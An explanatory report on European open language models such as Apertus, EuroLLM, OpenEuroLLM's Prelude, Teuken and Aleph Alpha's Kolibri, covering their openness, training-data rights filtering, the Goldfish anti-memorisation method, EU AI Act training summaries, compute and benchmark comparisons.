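# Apertus and other European open language models: OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, Teuken and Aleph Alpha

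## Which European projects build open language models, and how are they connected?

Apertus is a large language model from Switzerland. Two universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and published it in September 2025, free for anyone to download, inspect and adapt. The European Union funds two similar projects, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM. The German government paid for OpenGPT-X, which produced the model Teuken, and then for its successor, Soofi. Aleph Alpha, a company founded in Heidelberg, has sold and published its own models since before ChatGPT appeared.

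These teams mostly give two reasons for their work. First, the leading commercial models come from the United States and China and are trained mainly on English text, so they cover smaller European languages badly. Second, a government or firm that relies on such a model has little say over how it works or whether it stays available. The second concern is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or region can run and control without depending on foreign suppliers, though the projects use the term in different ways.

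A language model is a program that predicts text, and its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers measure training data in tokens too. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend, and they usually call the result an "instruct" model.

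"Open" can mean either open-weight or fully open. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its makers may keep the training data and code to themselves. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. In the Apertus technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) observe that most models described as open are only open-weight, and that their makers often disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

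### Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), released Apertus (Latin for "open") on 2 September 2025 in 8B and 70B versions, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the 70B model as the first fully open model of its size to be trained on that much text. The pretraining data covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. Post-training covered 149 languages.

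Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads Apertus with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project aims to provide trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations can build on. The team never set out to beat the commercial leaders, but some early users called the first version unusable within weeks of its launch, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the* (2026).

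Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team continued pretraining from the 1.0 weights, with another 4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which hosts Apertus for users outside Switzerland. The new data included images and sound as well as text, so Apertus 1.5 can read documents and diagrams. It can also process speech, though this is still experimental. The model has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering, and it can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. The team has separately published Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware.

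Swissinfo reports that the official roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Public AI promised it in "months, not years", which is consistent with 2027 but gives no specific date.

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one automated system can fetch the same files repeatedly. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's community work, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 external deployments and over a hundred derived versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. AI Singapore chose it as the foundation for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, because it is fully open. Since September the Swiss company Proton has also offered Apertus 1.5 in its assistant Lumo. Anchisi (2026) writes in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*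 that this gives the researchers direct feedback from everyday use for the first time. The team is also looking for more builders through Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons in Swiss cities and online that runs until May 2027.

### EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, the two EU-funded projects, are separate despite their similar names. EuroLLM is older and smaller, and its founders come largely from machine translation. André Martins of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon leads it with Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh and Pierre Colombo of Université Paris-Saclay. Its partners include the translation company Unbabel, Instituto de Telecomunicações, Sorbonne University, Naver Labs and the University of Amsterdam. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the European Research Council funded the project. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that allocates time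 on Europe's shared supercomputers, provided computing time.

The EuroLLM team published a 1.7B model and a 9B model in 2024, then a 22B model that it now calls its flagship. The larger two cover 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. With the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the team also released an improved 9B model, post-trained with the same recipe as the 22B model. It published two datasets as well: EuroWeb, the multilingual web text used to train the 22B model, and a new edition of EuroBlocks, a collection of instructions and answers for post-training. Previews are available of the team's next models, a 9B model that understands images and a very small one for phones and similar devices.

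OpenEuroLLM began in early 2025 and has 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, co-leads it. The EU pays part of the cost through its Digital Europe Programme.

OpenEuroLLM spent most of its first year on preparation. In July 2025, it and HPLT, a sister project for web data, published 38 small models, each trained on a single language (*Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2*, 2025). The models share one architecture, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. If the Finnish model does worse than the Spanish one, a researcher can therefore rule out model size and quantity of data as causes, and look instead at the quality of the text or at the test itself. The consortium then trained a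 further set of 2B models on 4 trillion tokens to work out how much of each language to include in a multilingual model's training data.

The full-sized models took longer. The consortium's schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, sets 31 July 2026 for the first models and 31 January 2028 for the final ones. In March 2026 the partners still planned an 8B model "by next summer" (*First year progress and next steps*, 2026). The consortium released Prelude, a model with 9.1 billion parameters, on 3 December, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). OpenEuroLLM's announcement, also titled *Prelude 9B*, calls it the project's first official model. No separate 8B model has come to light, so Prelude is most likely the promised one, slightly larger than planned and about four months late.

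Prelude is only a base model. It cannot hold a conversation and will not refuse harmful requests, and OpenEuroLLM advises against using it as a chatbot until someone has trained it further. The consortium expects to publish a post-trained version within weeks. On the model's page, OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude "experimental" and announces a 32B model as the next step. About 80% of Prelude's training data is English, mathematics and computer code, which is a little surprising given the project's mission. About 35 other languages make up the rest. Non-English text had twice that share in Apertus's training data.

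### Germany's public projects

Germany's economics ministry began funding the OpenGPT-X project in 2022. The Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and IIS led the consortium, which also included the Jülich research centre, TU Dresden, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Aleph Alpha and the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband. The consortium published Teuken-7B in November 2024. The model was trained from scratch on all 24 official EU languages, and roughly half of its training data was in languages other than English.

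Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models, succeeded that project and produced the model Soofi S in 2026. Both Fraunhofer institutes and DFKI stayed on, but Aleph Alpha did not join. KI Bundesverband, previously a partner, became the coordinator. The new members include TU Darmstadt, the universities of Würzburg and Hannover, and two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum.

### Aleph Alpha

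Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, and for a time it was Germany's best-known potential competitor to OpenAI. Its first family of models, Luminous, came out in 2022. Customers paid for access and could not download the weights. Aleph Alpha made its first major change to this approach in August 2024, when it published the weights of Pharia, a 7B model, under a licence limited to research and education.

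Only weeks later, Aleph Alpha shifted to selling software that companies and public authorities could use to run AI models, including those of other developers. Andrulis, then chief executive, said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. A company that sells such software can switch to whichever model is best that month, instead of having to keep its own model competitive with those of rivals who spend far more.

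Aleph Alpha later returned to model building and, on 3 October 2026, released Kolibri-1, an open-weight model for German and English that it trained from scratch on machines in Germany and Finland. Kolibri is a mixture of experts, which means the network consists of many smaller sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) explains that the model has 78 billion parameters but uses about 3.5 billion for any one token, so a computer needs enough memory for the whole model but does only as much arithmetic as a small one would require. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) finds the model's appeal in German-language specialisation, compliance with European law and efficient operation, and does not rank it as the strongest open-weight reasoning model. Kolibri is a narrower product than Luminous was meant to be, since it is aimed at German organisations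 rather than the general market.

By then Aleph Alpha had agreed to give up its independence and combine with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The two announced the plan in April 2026 and agreed terms on 16 September. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the joint company will keep the name Cohere, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. The Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Weinbach will be chief research officer, and Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will be chief operating officer. The Schwarz Group, a German retail conglomerate that owns part of Aleph Alpha, has pledged €500 million towards the next funding round.

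Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told the Canadian outlet BetaKit that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha. Press reports put the combined company's value at around $20 billion. They expected to close the deal before the end of 2026, subject to regulators' approval, and no report of a closing had appeared by early December. Cohere markets the combination as "transatlantic sovereign AI". Under a strict definition of sovereignty, that is close to a contradiction, because a German ministry would depend partly on a company run from Toronto. It may be sovereign enough for buyers who mainly want to avoid American and Chinese suppliers.

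### Other models

Other European developers also build open models. Mistral, a commercial company in France, is Europe's largest developer of open-weight models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a 30B open-weight model for 34 European languages. Its training alternated between weighting all languages equally and weighting them by how much text was available, to keep the smaller languages from being underrepresented. In July 2026, the European Commission's translation department released an open model for EU terminology and all 24 official languages. According to Slator, the department adapted Mixtral, an older Mistral model, rather than any of the EU-funded models.

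### What connects them

The most concrete links between the projects are shared data. The Swiss team used EuroBlocks, an EU-funded dataset from EuroLLM, as part of the post-training mix that shaped the first Apertus's behavior as an assistant. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM also built a dataset together, because most European languages have too little web text to fill a training run. OpenEuroLLM calls it the first comprehensive multilingual synthetic dataset for pretraining, where "synthetic" means that models generate or translate the text. Prelude's training mix includes a collection named MultiSynt, which is very probably this dataset or part of it.

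The projects also share institutions. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists among its partners Fraunhofer IAIS, Jülich and Aleph Alpha, which all worked on OpenGPT-X, and ellamind, which also works on Soofi. Another partner, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, runs MareNostrum 5, on which EuroLLM trained its 22B model. Aleph Alpha has also worked with ETH Zurich. Aleph Alpha's place in OpenEuroLLM will look different once it belongs to a company with a Canadian chief executive, but neither side has announced any change.

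The European projects rely at least as heavily on shared material from elsewhere. Apertus took its multilingual text from FineWeb-2, a web collection published by the company Hugging Face. Prelude follows the architecture of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and much of its English text comes from collections that American groups assembled. Apertus and EuroLLM both adapted their training code from Megatron-LM, which the American chipmaker Nvidia wrote. The projects disclose this reuse, and reusing good open work is sensible. But the models fit a loose notion of sovereignty better than a strict one, because Europeans control the finished models but only some of the data, code and designs used to make them.

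The teams also meet at the Open-Source LLM Builders Summit, which the Swiss universities first hosted in Geneva in July 2025. Around 50 initiatives and organisations saw a preview of Apertus there, according to EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*. At the second summit, in Lausanne on 9 February 2026, participants complained that the most important knowledge, such as data mixtures, training settings and failed experiments, is shared in private conversations and seldom published, according to EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*. Teams therefore repeat one another's work. The organisers hoped to hold the event twice a year and seem to be doing so. The Apertus website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, has a news item dated 30 September 2026 about another summit, with the subtitle "Blueprints for Global Collaboration".

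Switzerland's ties to the other European projects are mostly informal. No Swiss institution is a partner in EuroLLM or OpenEuroLLM, which are both EU-funded, but EuroLLM's members regard the Swiss as allies. *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM*, from the University of Edinburgh, names Apertus and OpenEuroLLM as fellow initiatives. Being outside the EU cannot fully explain Switzerland's absence, because the University of Oslo belongs to OpenEuroLLM and Edinburgh to EuroLLM. Switzerland had its own supercomputer, Alps, and built Apertus on it.

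## How open are the models, and how well do they respect data rights?

The projects share data with one another, but they differ widely in how much of their own work they release. The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, records which parts of its work each developer has published. Its entries go out of date quickly. The entry on the Swiss model, *Apertus*, dates from September 2025 and lists neither a technical report nor a peer-reviewed paper. The team has since published both, and the peer-reviewed paper is Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), *Apertus*. The index's *EuroLLM* (2026) records that the EuroLLM team has described its pretraining datasets, but the team has also released the web text from those datasets as EuroWeb. The table below takes these later releases into account.

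| Model | Weights | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Training code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Published, with intermediate versions | Published, with scripts to rebuild it | Published | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Published, but downloaders must share contact details | Public datasets, listed by name | Publication promised | Partly published at release | Apache 2.0 plus a use policy |
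| EuroLLM-22B | Published | Web text published, other datasets described | Published | Public frameworks | Apache 2.0 |
| Teuken | Published | Reportedly open | Reportedly open | Reportedly open | Unconfirmed |
| Pharia | Published | Described in broad terms | Not published | General codebase only | Non-commercial use only |
| Kolibri-1 | Published | Described in a public summary | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

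Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Pharia's licence, by contrast, bars commercial use. According to the index's *Pharia* entry, Aleph Alpha did not properly list the training data and mentioned only 7.7 trillion tokens of web pages and structured datasets. It also released a general codebase for training models, but no code specific to Pharia.

EuroLLM-22B comes much closer to Apertus. The main difference is in the code. For EuroLLM-22B, the index points to a public framework, but the scripts the developers ran would be more useful to someone trying to repeat the training.

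There is little evidence on Teuken. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mark it as fully open in a list of models they compared with Apertus, but give no details. The table leaves out Soofi S because no item-by-item account of it was found.

Apertus 1.5 was less open at release than its predecessor. On *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, the Swiss AI Initiative promised the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate versions "in the coming weeks".

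The Swiss team has also published the values it trained into Apertus. Its Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles, on matters such as accuracy, preventing harm and keeping humans in control, and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. The team used the Charter in post-training for controversial topics, which often have no neutral answer. It assembled about 73,000 controversial prompts, some from existing datasets and others that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had picked out of a larger collection. Qwen3-32B then scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter, and the team trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring ones.

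In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article of the Charter. This is not very surprising, since few people object to accuracy or courtesy, and the survey did not test how Apertus handles topics such as a contested referendum. A Chinese model judged which answers best reflected Swiss values, which is also slightly odd. But the Charter is public, so critics can at least dispute what it says.

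### How Apertus filters its training data

EU copyright law generally allows developers to mine publicly accessible text unless the rights holder has opted out. Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may not collect. The large web collections used for pretraining combine crawls made over more than a decade, and each crawl at best followed the robots.txt files in place at the time. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 are probably still in the collection.

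The Apertus team therefore applied websites' later refusals to earlier crawls. It ranked websites by how much text they contribute and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. Then it fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked any crawler on a list of common AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked content from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

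This goes well beyond respecting only the refusals in place at the time of the crawl, and no similar filter is known for the other models in the table. But the filter has gaps. The team treated a site as usable if its robots.txt was unavailable, even if the site had since gone offline and its owner could no longer object. Like any opt-out system, the filter also treats silence as consent, though many site owners have probably never thought about AI training. Some did not even write their own robots.txt file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files.

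The person who controls a site's robots.txt is often not the author, and a block on one site doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this on FineWeb-Edu, one of the English collections behind Apertus. Filtering reduced the share of documents with a long passage identical to one in a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%, a drop of only about a quarter. Most of the remaining matches were on other sites that had republished the text.

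Honouring refusals also changes the mix of text that remains. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects opt-outs will therefore lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation, unless other filters correct the imbalance.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 28 April 2026 as the cutoff for version 1.5's pretraining data, but the provider reused the robots.txt list from January 2025. The retroactive filter would have missed any site that opted out between those dates, and pages collected before the site opted out could remain. For image collections, the team excluded only sources that were already on its list.

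The other filters are simpler:

- **Personal data.** Software searches for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaces them with markers. It does not look for names, phone numbers or home addresses. The team also skipped mathematics and code, where the search raises too many false alarms.
- **Toxic text.** The team trained a classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. The cut is the same size however much toxic text a language contains, and the other 1,800 or so languages got no such filter.
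- **Licences.** For code and post-training data, the team kept only material under permissive licences. In post-training it also dropped datasets with unclear terms and those from providers that had opted out of AI training.

Even a permissive licence on a dataset leaves some rights questions open, because the people who compiled the dataset may not own its contents. For example, one of the speech collections in version 1.5 has an Apache licence, but its recordings come from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube.

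People can ask the Swiss AI Initiative to delete their personal data. The developers cannot simply remove a fact from a trained model, so they update their filters and aim to release new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to download the new version every six months, but users don't have to delete the old one.

### Training the model not to recite

Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and reproduce them word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. The Apertus team tried to prevent this with the Goldfish objective, a small change to how the model learns.

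In ordinary pretraining, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training process penalises it more the lower that probability was. Under the Goldfish objective, some tokens do not count towards the penalty:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

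If a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1, the ordinary penalty is the average over all four, about 1.27. If the fourth token is masked, the penalty is the average over the first three, about 0.92, and training doesn't push the model to raise that 0.1. The model still reads the masked token as context for what follows. But it wasn't trained to predict that token in this passage, so it may get it wrong when reproducing the text, and a wrong token tends to send the rest in a different direction.

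The Apertus team masked one token in fifty on average, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. The same tokens have to be masked each time a passage recurs, because otherwise the model would learn the masked tokens from another copy. The team's software ensures this by using a fixed calculation on the previous 50 tokens to decide whether to mask the next one.

The Swiss National AI Institute slightly overstates the effect when it says that this prevents verbatim memorization of sequences longer than 50 tokens. If the masked tokens fall more or less at random, about 36% of 50-token stretches contain none, and a model can sometimes predict a masked token correctly. A 500-token passage, however, would contain about ten masked tokens.

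To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. They then gave the models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the 500 tokens the models generated next with the real text, using Rouge-L, which is 1 for a perfect copy. They report scores of around 0.18 for both model sizes, about the same as for passages the models had never seen. More repetitions or a longer opening made little difference.

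When the models always chose the most likely next token, they often fell into repetitive loops, which can lower the score even if they have forgotten nothing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 70B model, this time choosing tokens with some randomness. The output became almost as varied as real prose, and the scores stayed at the same level. This makes the result fairly convincing for the planted passages.

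The method did fail on famous texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all of them came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many websites carry these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing. Even one extra token changes which words are masked, so the model can learn the whole passage from different copies. Those works are out of copyright, so reproducing them did no harm. But popular song lyrics and widely copied articles also circulate in slightly different versions, so the Goldfish objective probably protects them least.

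### What respecting opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues, whose work the three Apertus leads supervised, found that excluding websites that had opted out by January 2025 did not lower a model's average test score. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used the full FineWeb-Edu collection, and the other used a version that was 8% smaller because it excluded those sites. Across ten tests of general knowledge and language, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

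The filtered model's small lead is almost certainly noise. It comes entirely from one test, WinoGrande, where the filtered model scored 57.5% and the unfiltered one 52.2%, and guessing gives 50%. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by only about 0.3 points. But models this small do badly on hard exams (both got 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%), so such tests may not reveal a loss from filtering that a larger model would show.

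On more specific tests, the filtered model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at spotting statements that someone had altered to mislead it. It also did worse on medical questions. The researchers took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science questions.

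Fan and colleagues conclude that developers can currently respect robots.txt and still train good general models. That seems right for small models and for the opt-outs in place in early 2025. They did not test larger models, which can learn more of the rare facts found on only a few sites, and they note that the performance gap may widen as more site owners opt out.

Licence filtering in post-training had a larger measured effect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested it on an unfinished version of the 8B Apertus and found that it cut the average score across 13 tests from 0.466 to 0.435. Nearly all of the loss came from MMLU, which was marked in two ways. The score fell from 0.538 to 0.391 under lenient marking and from 0.513 to 0.253 under strict marking. Since the strict score fell much further, part of the loss was probably due to how the model formats its answers rather than to missing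 knowledge. The team accepted the lower scores for the sake of responsible development.

People who build on Apertus also think that restricting training data can reduce a model's quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open-source developer is unlikely to use some data, and that this affects performance and general capabilities. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus for its clients, said that relying on public, verifiable data can lead to a "slight quality gap" compared with developers who use licensed or undisclosed datasets, though he thinks it also strengthens digital sovereignty. These are informed impressions, not measurements, and they don't separate the effects of opt-outs, licences and the lack of paid-for data. Binaghi's colleague Federico Magnolfi said that catching up with the best American models would take new training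 runs, computing power and investment, so better data alone would not close the gap.

### Public summaries and their grades

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The template has sections on public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Providers must also explain how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and providers that do not comply risk fines.

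The law requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, but Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) point out that the AI Office gave no way to judge whether a summary is good enough. They developed a method for this at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Using its *Methodology*, the lab grades summaries separately on transparency and usefulness, each from A+ to F. A transparent summary is clear, accurate and consistent, and a useful one allows the people affected to understand the training and act on what they learn.

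*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most providers' summaries poor grades, typically C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The summary template asks which websites a provider crawled, but no provider had named them, so publishers cannot find out whether their work is in the training data.

Apertus 1.0 did far better. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) gives it 92.9% (A) for transparency and 97.1% (A+) for usefulness. In July, the lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) called the summary a role model and reported that the Swiss team wanted to improve it further.

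A month later, version 1.5 received only a C and a C+. Most of its summary scored as well as before, but the section on crawled data lowered the grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives that section 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The Swiss team had ticked "Yes" to say that it or someone acting for it had used crawlers, but gave no details. The "Yes" is puzzling because all the outside sources in the summary are public datasets that other groups assembled. Either the team did some crawling that it did not describe, or it ticked the wrong box.

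By December the grades had risen to B+ and A+, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The reason is not known. The most likely explanation is that the team completed or corrected the section on crawling, since that was the only part with a failing score and the lab updates its grades when providers revise their summaries.

Kolibri-1 has an A+ for transparency but a C+ for usefulness, so Aleph Alpha filled in the form very clearly but gave rights holders less to act on. Both models still compare well with the big commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+. Mistral Large 3 has two Cs, as does Command A+ from Cohere, Aleph Alpha's future parent company.

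The graded summaries include none for EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM or Teuken, and the lab does not list these models among the 46 whose summaries it considers missing. This does not mean they have broken the law. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and it often struggles to find summaries that do exist. Models that were on the market before August 2025, as Teuken was, also have until August 2027 to comply.

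A good grade does not show that the training was lawful, because the lab grades the document. A company that clearly described copying a library of pirated books could score well on transparency. EPFL's *Apertus* says that the makers developed the model with "due consideration" for Swiss data protection and copyright law and for the AI Act's transparency rules. For the legal argument under Swiss law, Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer readers to an assessment by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. Both lawyers also advise the Apertus project, so their opinion is not independent.

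## What did the projects spend, and how well do their models work?

Public projects build AI models using money, which they spend mostly on staff, and time on public supercomputers. Agencies grant that time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. These grants often don't appear in a project's budget, so a project with a small budget may still have used a great deal of computing power.

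### Money and supercomputer time

Apertus had more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps and money from the ETH Board, which oversees both universities. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU-hour, the computing time alone would cost about €20 million. The main run for the 70B model took about 6 million GPU-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. They think a well-prepared team could train the model on 4,096 chips in about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, and that the chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that there is some debate about this.

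OpenEuroLLM has a budget of €37.4 million, which averages less than €2 million for each of its 20 partners over three years. It has also secured time on four large EuroHPC supercomputers until the project ends. But in the project's progress report of March 2026, Hajič described finding the additional computing power needed for the final models as a significant challenge.

Besides its EU research funding, EuroLLM received three EuroHPC computing grants and money from Portugal's recovery plan, according to *EuroLLM-22B*. The team trained the 22B model on 400 Nvidia H100 chips in the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer and has a further 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, a newer machine in Jülich.

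Germany's economics ministry funded both Teuken and Soofi S, but no public figure for either grant has been found. The OpenGPT-X consortium trained Teuken on JUWELS, an older Jülich supercomputer, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Soofi team used about 253,000 GPU-hours on a commercial service, Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, between March and May 2026. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri-1 on 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same type the Soofi team used, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026).

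### How much computation went into each model

GPU-hours are a poor way to compare models, because newer chips do more work per hour. Researchers usually count the arithmetic operations in a training run instead, and a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per active parameter. Soofi S, like Kolibri, is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of the model's parameters, and only those count as active.

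| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Soofi S | 3.2 billion | 27 trillion | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| Kolibri-1 | 3.46 billion | 20 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |

The estimate for the larger Apertus is close to the Swiss team's figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴ and consistent with the team's measured training speed. At 723 tokens per second per chip, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, and the team reports about 6 million.

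Training Apertus 70B therefore took about 12 times as many operations as training EuroLLM-22B or Soofi S. The difference in GPU-hours between Apertus and Soofi S is larger, about 24 to 1, because each of the Soofi team's newer chips did nearly twice as much work per hour. Updating the 70B model to Apertus 1.5 took another 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is more than all of EuroLLM-22B's pretraining.

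All of these models are small next to the leading commercial ones. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, roughly six times as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus. Few leading companies publish exact figures for their newest models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and every model in the table is below that threshold.

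### EuroLLM-22B against Apertus

Most published test results for these models come from developers comparing their own model with rivals. The EuroLLM team reports that its 22B model beats Apertus 1.0 70B, which has three times as many parameters, on 14 of 18 tests. EuroLLM scored 54.5% against Apertus's 42.3% on MATH-500 (school and early university mathematics), 53.9% against 44.5% on HumanEval (writing short programs) and 50.8% against 41.9% on MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions). Apertus scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in English and across the EU languages.

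The Swiss team had earlier found the opposite. In its tests, Apertus 70B led on average in all five categories, from knowledge to coding. But the EuroLLM model in those tests was a preview that the EuroLLM team has since replaced. Both teams ran that same preview against Apertus 1.0 70B, so their results show how much depends on who does the testing:

| Test | Swiss team: Apertus | Swiss team: EuroLLM preview | EuroLLM team: Apertus | EuroLLM team: EuroLLM preview |
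|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2 | 72.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 67.9 | 65.3 |

On GSM8K and IFEval, each team found its own model slightly ahead. This could happen without bad faith, because the teams phrased the questions and marked the answers differently (the EuroLLM team had three other language models judge them), which can easily change a score by several points. A lead of two or three points in these reports therefore means little. The final EuroLLM-22B's leads of 9 to 12 points in mathematics, code and difficult exam questions are harder to dismiss.

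Those leads seem to come mainly from post-training. EuroLLM's base model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, trails that of Apertus, trained on 15 trillion, and its developers attribute the gap to that difference. The new post-training recipe raised EuroLLM-22B from 43.0% to 50.8% on MMLU-Pro, although the base model hardly changed. The recipe used about 10.6 million examples, many with answers written by stronger open models. The Apertus team restricted its post-training data by licence, which lowered accuracy to some extent. It also had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves many rivals' mathematics and coding.

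The translation results need more caution. In the EuroLLM team's run of WMT24++, a translation test, Apertus 70B scored 76.0 and the much smaller Apertus 8B scored 81.5. A larger model from the same family shouldn't translate worse, so something in the set-up may have lowered the 70B model's score. EuroLLM-22B scored 83.9, almost level with the best model in the comparison, Google's Gemma 3 27B, at 84.0.

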